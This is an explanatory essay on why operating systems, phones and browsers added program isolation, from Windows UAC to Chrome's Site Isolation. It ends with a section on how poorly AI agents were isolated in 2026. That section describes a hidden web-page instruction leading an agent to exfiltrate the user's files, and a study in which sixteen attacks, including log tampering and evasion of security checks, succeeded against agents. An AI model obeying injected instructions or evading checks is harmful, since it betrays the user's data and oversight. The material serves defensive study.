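User Account Control, which Microsoft introduced in Windows Vista, let people keep their administrator accounts but gave most of their programs less authority. Windows gives each process a token that records whose process it is and what rights it has. When an administrator signs in to Vista, Windows prepares two tokens, one with a standard user's rights and one with full administrator rights. Programs normally start with the standard token. If a program needs more authority, for example to install software for all users, Windows shows a permission prompt. If the administrator approves, the program runs with the administrator token.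 A person with a standard account has to enter an administrator's password instead.

Before showing the permission prompt, Windows switches to a secure desktop, a separate screen that belongs to the system, with a dimmed picture of the user's desktop behind the prompt. Otherwise, a malicious program could cover its own name in the prompt with a trusted company's, or fake the user's click.

Many old programs would have failed with a standard token, so Windows redirected some of their writes. If an old game tries to save its high scores in its program folder, which standard users can't change, Windows saves them to a private copy in the user's folders instead. It gives the game that copy when the game next reads the file, so the game works and the protected folder stays unchanged. Windows does the same for settings in the registry, its settings database. Microsoft had used a similar trick in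 NTVDM, which gave old programs an imitation of the system they were written for.

If the malicious game from 2003 had run on Vista with a standard token, it could not have replaced parts of Windows or switched off the firewall unless the user approved a prompt. But many games had installers that needed administrator rights, and a user who wanted the game would probably have approved the prompt. Even without those rights, the game could have deleted the letters.

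### How the prompts changed software

Russinovich wrote that the main purpose of the prompts was convenience, not security. If people had needed to switch to a separate account to install a program, most would have switched once and stayed there. Developers would have kept writing programs for administrators. The prompts let people work with a standard user's rights most of the time, and they revealed every program that requested more.

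Microsoft collected data from customers who had agreed to share it, and Fathi published the results.

| | Vista at first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 (August 2008) |
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% (Service Pack 1) |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 (Service Pack 1) |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% (Service Pack 1) |

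The number of programs and tasks that caused prompts fell by 78%. Developers may not have caused all of the decline. The count included installers, and Fathi acknowledged that people install more software and change more settings when a computer is new, so prompts become rarer as it ages. But new customers were buying Vista throughout the period, so aging computers are unlikely to explain most of the decline.

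A session lasts from logging on to logging off, or at most 24 hours. The share of sessions with a prompt fell by only a third. One reason it fell less than the count of programs is that the count gives an obscure utility as much weight as a popular one. Another is that Windows caused about 40% of all prompts. Its components took up more of the top 50 in Service Pack 1 because other companies had reduced their prompts faster than Microsoft.

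The prompts worked on developers by making the unnecessary use of administrator rights a problem for them as well as for their users. Before Vista, a company faced no consequences among home users if its program used those rights unnecessarily. On Vista, its customers had to approve a prompt every time they opened the program, and they could complain or choose a competitor's. Since the Vista beta, customers had asked for a list of programs that could skip the prompt. Microsoft refused because an installer given administrator rights once could have added its own program to the list, leaving the developer no reason to fix the program. This fits Anderson's prediction that a vendor can impose security on developers after it has won the market.

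### How the prompts changed users

People also learned to click "Continue" when these prompts appeared. One customer complained about having to confirm what they had just told the computer to do. Downloading a program in Internet Explorer often produced two warnings in a row, one from the browser and one from Windows.

An approval rate of 91% does not prove that people were careless. If 99 out of 100 prompts come from harmless programs that the user meant to run, a perfectly careful user approves 99%. But people may approve harmful requests just as readily, in which case the prompts would stop only about one harmful request in eleven.

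Microsoft's lab study is better evidence of inattention. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi wrote that Microsoft worried people were approving prompts out of habit because there were so many. Poor wording was also to blame, since 83% of participants could explain a redesigned version. But they were looking at a new dialog in a laboratory and might have paid less attention after seeing it every day for a year.

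Microsoft then tested whether fewer prompts would be better. *Update on UAC*, a February 2009 post by DeVaan, describes two groups of people using an early build of Windows 7. One group kept Vista's setting. The other saw prompts when programs tried to change the system, but not when they changed Windows settings themselves. People found the prompts irritating if they saw more than two in a session. More than two prompts appeared in 1 session in 6.7 with Vista's setting and 1 in 24 with the quieter one.

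The two groups had malware on their computers about equally often. If the extra prompts had protected people, the group that saw more of them should have had less malware. But both groups still saw prompts when they installed software, so the test does not show that the installation prompts were useless. DeVaan also did not give the size of the groups, and a small study could easily have missed a real difference.

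Microsoft made the quieter setting the default in Windows 7. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that the company chose it with the 75% of machines that had a single administrator account in mind. People could still choose Vista's setting or turn the prompts off.

### Why Microsoft did not call it a security boundary

DeVaan wrote that "UAC is not a security boundary." Microsoft uses that term for a barrier when it commits to treating any way through as a vulnerability and fixing it. According to Russinovich, Microsoft had hoped early in Vista's design to build such a boundary between standard programs and those with administrator rights, but gave up because of usability and compatibility with existing software.

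*Windows Administrator Protection*, a 2026 analysis by a Google Project Zero security researcher, attributes the main weakness to the two tokens belonging to the same account. For example, a user might install an add-on that appears whenever a program shows a window for opening files. People expect the add-on to work in every program, including those with administrator rights, so Windows keeps its settings where programs with and without those rights can read them. A malicious program with a standard token can change those settings so that the next legitimate program the user approves loads the malicious code and gives it administrator rights. The secure desktop doesn't help, because the prompt is genuine and names a program the user trusts.

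Windows 7 added another weakness. To reduce the number of prompts, it let many of its own components obtain administrator rights without asking, and other programs could exploit those components to get the same rights. Russinovich argued that this made no difference to malware, which could already get in when the user approved something. The Google researcher considered it more serious, because most routes to administrator rights produced a prompt on Vista, while some on Windows 7 didn't. Both points are correct, but when there is a prompt, the user can at least refuse. A public collection now lists 81 ways to bypass User Account Control. Malware regularly uses known ones, and some still work without a prompt on the latest version of Windows 11.

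User Account Control is not a reference monitor, since programs can bypass it. Hardware cost had little to do with this, because a second access token uses very little memory. The obstacle to making it one was that people expected their programs and settings to keep working together as before.

Even a perfect boundary would have left the user's own data exposed. Russinovich noted that malware with only standard rights could steal or delete all of it, start itself at every login, or add the computer to a network controlled by an attacker. Much malware failed on Vista at first because its authors had also assumed that every user was an administrator. But they could rewrite their programs, as legitimate developers were doing.

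### Administrator protection

Microsoft's planned replacement puts the two levels of authority in different accounts. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, the user works with a standard token and confirms each administrative task with the kind of identity check used to sign in. Windows then creates a token for a hidden administrator account, which has its own folders and settings. It gives the token to the program and destroys it when the program ends. The malicious add-on would no longer work, because a program running under the hidden account does not read the user's settings.

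That separation also breaks legitimate uses. A program running with administrator rights loses its customized settings and may be unable to reach network drives or use the user's existing sign-ins. Microsoft advises against turning the separation on for people who need Hyper-V or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which run other operating systems. It also warned developers that users might see more prompts, because Windows components no longer get administrator rights automatically. This undoes part of what Windows 7 did to make prompts less irritating.

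The feature's release has been slow. Microsoft asked the Google researcher to examine it beforehand, and he found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently, all of which Microsoft fixed. The feature appeared in an optional update in October 2025, but Microsoft had disabled it by December 1 because of an application compatibility problem. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26220.7961 (Beta Channel)* (2026) reported its return to testers in March. Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026) described the start of the general rollout, with the feature off by default.

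Microsoft also became more cautious about what it promised. In its documentation, it had called Administrator protection a new security boundary and promised to fix reported bugs, but in the August release notes it wrote that the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary." Most Windows users still have the permission system introduced with Vista nineteen years ago.

Some other companies' software was not ready either. Users replying to Brink's Windows forum guide, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, reported that utilities from AMD, Logitech and Intel now prompted them for administrator rights. These are only a few reports, but they resemble the complaints about Vista.

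### Access to the user's own files

By 2014, most Windows users had privilege separation in the limited sense that Windows usually asks before a program changes the system. By default, a desktop program can still read its user's letters without permission.

Microsoft intends to change this. Its *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (February 2026) announces prompts like those on smartphones when a program tries to use files, the camera or the microphone. It plans to introduce them in phases and has promised developers that existing "well-behaved apps" will continue to work. That promise will be hardest to keep for files, because backup programs, search tools and antivirus software have good reasons to read nearly every file.

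The first controls reached testers in August. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 is getting a major privacy upgrade* (2026) found that an experimental version of Windows had separate switches for each desktop program's access to the camera, microphone and location. Until then, a single camera switch covered all desktop programs, so users could not block a game's access without also blocking their video-calling program's. Windows Central's *Windows 11 will soon let you block camera and mic access* reported that Microsoft had not mentioned the change in its release notes.

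A switch avoids part of the problem that Microsoft found in 2008, since the user makes one decision about a program instead of approving each action. But the switches in the August test did not cover files. A malicious game downloaded to an ordinary Windows PC can still read the letters and send them to a stranger without triggering a prompt.

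## Testing the explanations on phones and browsers

All four explanations come from the history of Windows and the Macintosh, so the fact that they fit that history is only weak evidence for them. Phones and web browsers are a better test, because their designers faced the same choice later and under different conditions. The most useful cases are new platforms with no old software to run, and established ones that had to add isolation on cheap hardware.

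| Explanation | New platform with no old software | Established platform on cheap hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost | Isolates programs from the start if it can afford the hardware | Waits for cheaper memory, and begins with the more powerful machines |
| Backward compatibility | Isolates programs from the start | Waits until developers convert old programs or the vendor abandons them |
| Market incentives | Leaves isolation out while it tries to attract developers | Adds isolation after it has won its market |
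| Visible disasters | Leaves isolation out until something goes badly wrong | Adds isolation soon after a disaster |

If compatibility explains the delay, a new platform should adopt isolation early, because it has no old programs to break. The market-incentives explanation predicts that it will adopt isolation late, because it needs to attract developers more than established platforms do.

### The Amiga

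Commodore's Amiga, released in 1985, was a new home computer with no old software to run. It needed memory protection more than the Macintosh did, because it ran several programs at once. Commodore still left protection out, so compatibility with old software can't have been the original reason. The Amiga used the same 68000 processor as the Macintosh and had no memory-management unit.

Shared memory also made the Amiga fast, because its programs and system constantly exchanged messages and could pass a message's address instead of copying the message. In a long argument about this design on an Amiga newsgroup, the programmer Merritt (1989) called it a "mixed blessing" because any faulty program could crash the machine. He wrote that the cause was usually something simple, such as a program writing to the wrong address.

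Merritt pointed out that other fast systems kept programs apart by default and let them share memory on request. By 1989 a more powerful Amiga could have had the hardware for this. But he thought Commodore could not add protection cleanly, because the system used shared memory for its messages and let programs modify its records directly. The Amiga had started four years earlier with no old software to support, but now it had its own compatibility problem. Commodore still hadn't solved it when it went bankrupt in 1994.

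### Symbian's capabilities

Symbian, the leading smartphone system of the mid-2000s, already had memory protection. *Symbian phone Security* (de Haas, 2005) lists the separation of processes among the system's features. But Symbian lacked privilege separation. According to O'Reilly's guide to programming these phones in Python, the system fully trusted every program, so any program could disable the phone, run up a large bill or spy on its owner.

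Symbian introduced version 9 in 2005. It limited programs with capabilities, which are rights to use particular groups of protected system functions. Most functions needed none, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Developer Product Briefs* (2006). *Assessment of Mobile Security Platforms* describes two further rules: a program's capabilities could not change while it ran, and it could load only shared libraries that were at least as trusted as itself. Without the second rule, an attacker could have written a harmful library and used the rights of any trusted program that loaded it. Symbian also gave programs private storage, which it called data caging. In *Symbian OS Platform Security Model*, Li, Reshetova and Aura (2010) count data caging among the main parts of the design, along with capabilities, three tiers of trust and a signing scheme called Symbian Signed.

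Developers who submitted a program for signing had to list the capabilities they wanted, and Franklin Heath (2009) notes that programs requesting dangerous ones faced tougher criteria. Phone manufacturers and networks decided what unsigned programs could do. All About Symbian's *Symbian OS 9* explains that a phone might prompt its owner to decide whether such a program could send a text message, or might block it.

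Symbian did have an installed base, but version 9 could not run programs built for earlier versions. Tech Monitor reported that the source code remained compatible, so developers could largely rebuild their programs rather than rewrite them. Breaking compatibility also had a benefit unrelated to security, because it suited new compilers that were expected to make demanding programs about 30% faster. People generally got a new version of Symbian by buying a new phone, so the programs on their old one kept working.

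Symbian was one of Anderson's examples of a vendor that adds security after winning its market. Its direct customers were phone manufacturers, which paid $7.25 a phone for the first two million and $5 after that, and phone networks strongly influenced what those manufacturers sold. Visual Studio Magazine lists protecting the network and supporting copy protection among the aims of the redesign, along with protecting the user. Networks could refuse to sell a phone, which gave them an influence over its software that households didn't have over Windows.

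The role of disasters is harder to judge. Cabir, the first worm for Symbian phones, appeared in 2004, only months before Symbian announced version 9, so it is unlikely to have prompted the redesign.

### The iPhone and Android

Apple sold the iPhone for a year before it let other companies write programs for it. When Apple opened the App Store in July 2008, it put each of those programs in a sandbox with its own directory. The iPhone's operating system came from Mac OS X, so it already isolated processes. The first model had 128 MB of memory, about a thousand times as much as the first Macintosh, so the memory that page tables used no longer mattered.

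No iPhone owner had a program that depended on reading another program's files, so the sandbox took nothing away. Apple's control of the store helped prevent such dependence from developing. Apple reviewed every program and could reject any that used undocumented functions. Macintosh developers had relied on undocumented details of the old system for years, and Apple had needed Carbon to move their programs off them. On the iPhone, Apple could stop developers from relying on such details before thousands of programs did.

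Android, which reached its first phone a few months later, adapted a much older mechanism. Its kernel, Linux, was designed to keep different users' files separate on a shared machine. Android treats each program as a separate user. It assigns the program a user ID at installation, as *Google Android* (2009) explains, and runs it in its own process.

Suppose a word processor has user ID 10,042 and a malicious game has 10,057. The word processor saves a letter in its own directory, and the kernel records that the file belongs to user 10,042. When the game tries to open the letter, the kernel compares the two numbers and denies access. On Windows XP or Vista, both programs would have run under the same user account, and the game could have read the letter.

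The same user ID also controls access to the phone's other functions. When a program requests the phone's location, the location service checks whether that user ID has permission, according to *The Android Platform Security Model* (2023). Programs can still cooperate. For example, an address book can open the text-message program's editor, which can send a text because it runs with the message program's rights, but the address book doesn't gain the right to send texts itself.

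The largest gap in Android's sandbox was in shared storage. Memory cards commonly used a file system that did not record who owned a file, so a program's user ID could not protect a letter it saved there. Android 10, released in 2019, limited each program to its own directory on shared storage and the media files it had created. By then programs had relied on open storage for eleven years, so even a platform that began with isolation had to retrofit part of it.

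Google had much less control than Apple over what people installed. Android requires every program to be signed, but *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) notes that developers can sign with certificates they make themselves. Matching signatures show that two programs come from the same developer, not that anyone has approved them. The kernel applies the same rules to every program, whether or not it came from a store. Control of the store therefore wasn't necessary for isolation, though it probably made strict rules easier for Apple to maintain.

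The two phones count against the simple version of the market incentives explanation. Apple and Google were both trying to attract developers in 2008, yet both restricted them from the first day. The earlier example of a publisher expecting a $50,000 profit suggests why the restrictions did so little harm. Security rules wiped out that profit by adding $100,000 of work, but most of that work would have gone into changing a finished program. A publisher writing a new program can follow the rules from the beginning. If that adds only $10,000 of work, the publisher still makes $40,000. Security rules drive developers away mainly when the developers already have software that breaks the rules.

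Neither company waited for a disaster on its own phone. Their engineers had seen what worms did to Windows, which may have influenced them. But if a disaster on any earlier platform counts, the visible disasters explanation fits every system designed after 2003, which makes it almost impossible to disprove.

### Chrome's confined page processes

By 2008 web browsers had become platforms for applications such as mail and document editors, but they protected their users badly. Barth, Jackson and Reis report in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* that Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 typically ran with the user's full authority, so an attacker who exploited one flaw could use all of it. Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista could run with fewer rights, which kept an attacker from changing the user's files but not from reading them.

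Google's Chrome, released that September, divided the work between a privileged process, which its designers called the browser kernel, and a number of confined processes called rendering engines. The browser kernel manages windows, stores passwords, and uses the network and the disk. The rendering engines, roughly one for each tab, interpret pages, scripts and images. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that the developers could not hope to write perfect code for a project of that size, so they wanted to limit what an attacker could do with a mistake. On Windows, a rendering engine runs with a token so restricted that it fails almost every access check.

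Suppose a web page contains an image that exploits a flaw in the browser, and the attacker wants a letter from the user's disk. In Firefox 3, the attacker's code could open the file. In Chrome, it controls only a rendering engine, and Windows blocks that process from opening the file. The code can ask the browser kernel to upload the letter, but the kernel does so only if the user has selected that file for upload or dragged it onto the page. Chrome needs no permission prompt because choosing the file already shows what the user wants. User Account Control had no such action to rely on, so it had to interrupt people with a prompt.

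The developers found a real example before Chrome's release. A flaw in the code that read XML, a common data format, let a page request content from any address, including files on the user's disk. The browser kernel blocked the requests for files but fetched pages from other websites, which an attacker could have read.

Barth and colleagues also examined 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 let an attacker run code, and 38 of the 54 (70%) were in components that Chrome confined. All three researchers had worked on Chrome, and they acknowledged that counting flaws is an imperfect way to measure security, but the analysis suggests that they put the sandbox in the right place.

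Chrome's designers decided that existing websites should work unchanged under its restrictions, and they visited the 500 most popular sites by hand to fix whatever did not work. Chrome passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests. This was possible because web pages had never had direct access to the browser's memory or the disk. They used a defined set of browser functions, and Chrome could carry out the same requests from a different process. Microsoft could not preserve compatibility as easily for DOS programs because they had bypassed the operating system.

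Plug-ins, such as the Flash Player that many sites used for video, were more like DOS programs. They were built to write files, use the camera and run as a single copy for the whole browser. Chrome gave each plug-in its own process but, by default, left it outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. Chrome also let a compromised rendering engine read the cookies of every website, which could be enough to get into the user's accounts. Experimental browsers had separated sites more strictly, but many pages did not work in them. Chrome's protection therefore had gaps where stricter isolation would have broken existing plug-ins and pages, as we would expect if compatibility was what delayed isolation.

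Market incentives again fit poorly, since Google chose the stricter design for Chrome when it was a new browser with few users. But Google did the work itself and asked almost nothing of website developers. People could also see a benefit, because a crash in one tab usually left the others open. As for disasters, malware that installed itself from web pages was a familiar problem by 2008, and stopping it was one of the designers' main goals.

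Apple soon adopted a similar division. MacRumors' *Apple's WebKit2 Coming Soon, Will Offer 'Sandboxing' of Processes* (2010) describes how Apple built separate page processes into WebKit, the engine behind Safari, so that other programs could use them.

### Firefox and its add-ons

In 2009, Mozilla began work on splitting Firefox into separate processes. Ars Technica's *Mozilla sets plan to dump Firefox add-ons, move to Chrome-like extensions* (2015) reports that Mozilla put the project, called Electrolysis, on hold in 2011 and resumed it in 2013. Ordinary users only began receiving it in August 2016.

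The main obstacle was add-ons, small programs that people installed to customize the browser. Thousands of developers had written them, and an add-on could change almost any part of Firefox. An add-on that increased a page's contrast, for example, used to share a process with the page and change the colors directly. Once the page was in a different process, the add-on had to load some of its code there, send that code a message and wait for an answer, which would never come if the user had closed the tab. Developers had to rewrite such add-ons, and other add-ons could not work under the new design at all. Chrome had avoided the problem by launching without add-ons and later giving them a limited interface.

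Memory was the other obstacle. When Mozilla paused the project, many Firefox users had too little memory to run several processes. By April 2016, Mozilla (2016) found that the new version used 10 to 20% more memory than the old one, but still half as much as Chrome with the same sites open. To save memory, the first release put all web pages in a single extra process, so a crash in one page could still crash the others, but not Firefox's own windows.

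The memory problem shrank as memory became cheaper and Mozilla made Firefox more efficient, but developers still had to convert their add-ons. Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* (2015) announced Electrolysis together with a new extension interface, largely compatible with Chrome's, and an approximate schedule for ending support for the old add-ons. Mozilla's *Exciting Improvements Delivered Today in Firefox for Desktop and Android* describes starting Electrolysis with 1% of users and expanding it to nearly half if nothing went wrong. People whose add-ons were not ready stayed on the single-process version, according to Mozilla, so those who had customized Firefox most waited longest. On November 14, 2017, Mozilla released Firefox 57, which ran only the new kind of extension.

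That was more than nine years after Chrome's release. Some of the delay was avoidable. Mozilla spent part of it making the old design feel faster, and it tried out Electrolysis on a phone system before finishing it for Firefox. It also hesitated because it did not want to lose the add-ons, which gave people a reason to choose Firefox. Compatibility and market incentives together discouraged the change, much as they had when Adobe rejected Rhapsody. The wait did not save the add-ons, because other changes to Firefox kept breaking them and many developers gave up before Electrolysis arrived.

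No outbreak forced Mozilla to act. Chrome did, by showing users a browser that froze less often.

### Site Isolation

Chrome's first design protected the user's files from websites, but it did not reliably protect websites from each other. A page can contain a frame that displays a page from another site, such as an advertisement, and Chrome used to put both pages in one process. An attacker could therefore load a victim's webmail into the same process as a malicious page and use a browser flaw to read the messages.

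Site Isolation restricts each process to pages from a single site. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes a five-year project in which about 350 people added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Much of that work went into keeping old pages running. When a page refers to a frame in another process, the browser supplies a stand-in that passes messages through the browser's privileged process. Even searching for a word on a page had to change, because the browser now has to collect results from several processes without revealing one site's content to another.

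Separate processes were not enough, because pages are allowed to load images and scripts from other sites. A malicious page could request the user's mail as if it were an image. No image would appear, but the mail would now be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore checks certain kinds of data before they reach a page. If it had relied only on the labels that websites put on their files, it would have blocked 20% of responses, including many that were harmless but mislabeled. Also inspecting the start of each file reduced the share of blocked responses to below 1%.

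Compatibility also determined where Google drew the boundary. Chrome treats mail.example.com and shop.example.com as one site, so they can share a process. Separating such subdomains could have broken as many as 13.4% of page loads, because those pages change their identity to work with others under the same domain name.

Google measured the cost among Windows users in October 2018.

| | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
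|---|---|---|
| Page processes, median | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Memory per page process, median | 87 MB | 42 MB |
| Total browser memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Total browser memory, 99th percentile | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB |

Total memory use rose by 9 to 13%, far less than the number of processes, because each process had less to do. Tests on single pages showed much larger increases, such as 89% for a page that needed ten processes. The increase is smaller in ordinary use because people usually have several tabs open, and Chrome can put frames from the same site into one process. The median increase of 75 MB is about 1% of the memory in a computer with 8 GB. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to appear.

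### Spectre and three browsers

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how processors save time. A processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded stays in its cache, a small store of recently used memory.

Suppose a letter is in the same process as a malicious script. The script makes the processor run ahead past a check and read one byte of the letter. Before the processor detects the mistake and discards the byte, it also accesses one of 256 places in memory, depending on the byte's value. That place is now in the cache, so when the script times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places, the fastest one reveals the byte. The script then repeats this for the next byte. The attack requires no flaw in the browser, and page tables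 don't prevent it because the letter is in the script's own process.

Browser makers first responded by reducing the precision of the clocks that scripts could use. Some also changed how they compiled scripts, which slowed certain tasks by up to 15%. Reis and colleagues considered both measures incomplete. Site Isolation instead keeps data from different sites in separate processes, but it still depends on the processor and operating system to block attacks between processes.

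Google had started Site Isolation years before Spectre became public. It isolated the pages of browser extensions in 2017, and that December it let companies isolate selected websites. *Mitigating Spectre With Site Isolation in Chrome* (2018) quotes Reis's July 2018 announcement that Google had turned the feature on for all sites in Chrome 67 for desktop computers. Spectre "raised [the project's] urgency," Reis and colleagues wrote, and made the team willing to accept the extra memory use. Google would probably have released Site Isolation without Spectre, but perhaps later or for fewer sites.

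Other browser makers learned of the same danger but had less existing work to build on. Mozilla began its version of site isolation in April 2018, and The Hacker News (2021) reported three years later that the rollout had started. Apple took longer. A developer wrote on WebKit's mailing list in March 2023 that WebKit's site isolation was at an early stage. At the end of May 2026, Liu (2026) proposed a test option that would simulate having it on by default, which suggests it was still off by default.

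A public demonstration of an attack did not hurry Apple much. In January 2025 researchers published attacks on Apple's processors that could expose the contents of e-mail in Safari, according to CASA (2025), a German security research center. Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns against Apple's restrictions on other browser engines on the iPhone, says the e-mail attack does not work on rival browsers that can use their own engines, because those browsers isolate sites. Under Apple's restrictions, iPhone users gain little by switching browsers, so Apple has less to lose by waiting, though there is no direct evidence that this caused the delay. Performance was also a concern, and Niwa (2025), another WebKit developer, proposed letting several embedded sites share a process for that reason.

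Spectre therefore led the company that had nearly finished the work to make the change within about six months, while one that had only begun took three years. Windows XP's firewall had followed the same pattern, since it already existed and Microsoft only had to turn it on after Blaster.

Chrome on phones offers a separate test of whether hardware limits delayed process isolation. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says site isolation came to Android in Chrome 77, and only for sites where users log in. PortSwigger dates that release to September 2019, more than a year after the desktop version. Phones had less memory, and Android closed background pages so often that fewer remained to share a process. The company, the websites and the threat were the same as on the desktop, so the hardware difference most likely explains both the delay and the narrower protection.

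### How the explanations score

The table shows whether each explanation would have led someone to expect what happened.

| Case | Outcome | Hardware cost | Backward compatibility | Market incentives | Visible disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amiga, 1985 | No memory protection | Yes | No at launch, yes by 1989 | Yes | Yes |
| Symbian, 2005 | Limited programs' rights and broke old software | No test | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
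| iPhone, 2008 | Sandboxed other companies' programs from the start | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Android, 2008 | Separate user IDs from the start | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chrome, 2008 | Confined pages but not plug-ins | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Firefox, 2009–2017 | Separate processes after a long delay | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Site Isolation on desktops, 2018 | On for all sites | Partly | Yes | No test | Partly |
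| Site Isolation on Android, 2019 | On for some sites | Yes | No | No test | No |
| Safari, 2018–2026 | Site isolation apparently still off by default | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No |

The evidence from phones and browsers is consistent with two of the explanations, backward compatibility and hardware cost. Compatibility explains the long delay in Firefox and the gaps in Chrome. No case contradicts the hardware cost explanation, partly because it predicts so little once memory is cheap. It can predict when a vendor will be able to isolate programs, but not whether the vendor will do so, as Microsoft's delay after 1996 shows.

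Market incentives explain the delay mainly in combination with compatibility. Three newcomers adopted strict designs in 2008, which contradicts the idea that a vendor leaves security out until it has won its market. Developers objected when they had existing software to convert, as at Apple and Mozilla, and vendors gave way because they needed those developers. Visible disasters are also only part of the explanation. A disaster can make a company release a protection that is nearly ready, but getting it to that point takes years of earlier work.

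These conclusions rest on perhaps five independent cases, and someone else might score several of them differently. Five of the nine rows are about browsers, whose makers watched each other closely and faced the same threats. The iPhone and Android opened to developers within months of each other, and both had kernels that already isolated processes. The best evidence comes from comparing Chrome on desktops with Chrome on phones, which tests hardware cost, and Chrome with Firefox, which tests compatibility. The second comparison is imperfect because Google also had far more money than Mozilla.

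## What isolation AI agents have in 2026

An AI agent on a personal computer has the same memory protection as any other program, but the limits on what it can do with its user's authority vary by product, and many are optional.

### From a message to an effect

Suppose someone asks an agent to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use this request to trace what happens inside the agent:

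1. The gateway, which handles the agent's messages, checks whether the sender is allowed to give it instructions.
2. The runtime, the program that operates the agent, assembles a long text for the language model. The text contains standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, descriptions of the available tools, and the request.
3. The model replies with a tool call, in this case to fetch the forecast.
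4. The runtime carries out the call and adds the result to the text.
5. The model receives the longer text and replies with another tool call, to write the spreadsheet. The loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a maximum number of steps.
6. The gateway sends the user a reply.

The model has no authority over the computer. It often runs on another company's servers and can only return text. But the runtime is normally a process that the user started, so on Windows it and any command it starts have the user's token. When the runtime writes the spreadsheet, the kernel checks the user's rights. When it contacts a calendar or mail service, it uses the passwords or keys the user has given it.

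Now suppose the weather page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's letters to a stranger. The page's author has no account on the computer and could not open the letters. But the model's context, all the text it works from, contains both the page and the user's request, and the model can't reliably tell instructions from data. If the model outputs a request to open the letters, the runtime opens them with the user's authority.

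### Sixteen attacks on four agents

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their files, e-mail and messaging accounts. It can gain new abilities by installing skills, which are instructions written by other people, sometimes bundled with programs. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, the code-sharing site.

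In that time, researchers recorded more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, including 5 critical and 41 high-severity. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. The number of vulnerabilities partly reflects scrutiny, because a popular project attracts more people looking for flaws.

Pirch and colleagues compared OpenClaw with three similar agents. IronClaw is a rewrite that puts security first and runs many of its tools in a sandbox. Nanobot is a small agent with a main loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs an unmodified copy of OpenClaw inside a container that restricts which files and network addresses the agent can reach.

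Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user of an operating system. The runtime corresponds to the kernel, tools to system calls, skills to programs, and the model's context to memory. They argue that a runtime should enforce its rules even when someone has tricked the model, as a kernel does when someone has tricked the user.

All four agents mix trusted and untrusted text in one context, so the output of one tool can affect how the agent uses the next. Programs on Windows 3.1 shared memory in much the same way. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs, but none of the four agents did this.

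They installed each agent in a virtual machine and restored the machine to the same saved state before every attack. They watched from inside the kernel for the effect the attacker wanted, such as a write to a protected file, rather than relying on the agent's account. They mostly kept the recommended settings but turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default. The attacker could send the agent messages or supply a malicious skill but had no direct access to the computer. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

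| Aim of the attack | Attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in extra commands or code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cross between users or skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reach the agent's code, settings or secrets | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Send messages or fetch pages without permission | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alter logs or evade security checks | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
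| Total successful | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, mostly because they lacked the features involved.

NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a container, so comparing the two is the best test of what a container adds. NemoClaw stopped five of the sixteen attacks. Four targeted the agent's code, settings or secrets, and the fifth fetched arbitrary web pages. It stopped none of the attacks that crossed between users or skills, because those took place inside the agent.

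Some of the failures matter little to a household. For example, an attacker can steal another user's data only if several people share the agent. The tests show that an attack can work but don't measure how often it would. The choice of model seems to have made little difference. When Pirch and colleagues repeated IronClaw's tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the models still carried out most attacks, although some of the attacks had to be reworded.

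### 116 mechanisms from textbooks

Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, whose makers control them more tightly. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied those agents, starting with operating systems instead of attacks. They listed 116 mechanisms described in standard textbooks, from process identifiers to memory limits, and looked for a counterpart to each in agents' documentation, source code and published research.

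Only 11 of the mechanisms carried over intact, and 65 (56%) were missing. Another 26 were degraded, meaning the function existed but its protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that did not cover every route. The remaining 14 existed in a form so different that the usual reasoning about them no longer applied. Li and colleagues also identify five problems for which operating systems offer no ready defense.

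The 11 intact mechanisms include four protections, all of which act between the agent and the rest of the computer: address spaces, virtualization, sandboxing, and hooks, which can intercept a tool call before it runs. The missing mechanisms are mostly protections inside the agent, such as separate privilege levels. All six mechanisms for limiting resource use are missing, as are nine of the 12 file mechanisms.

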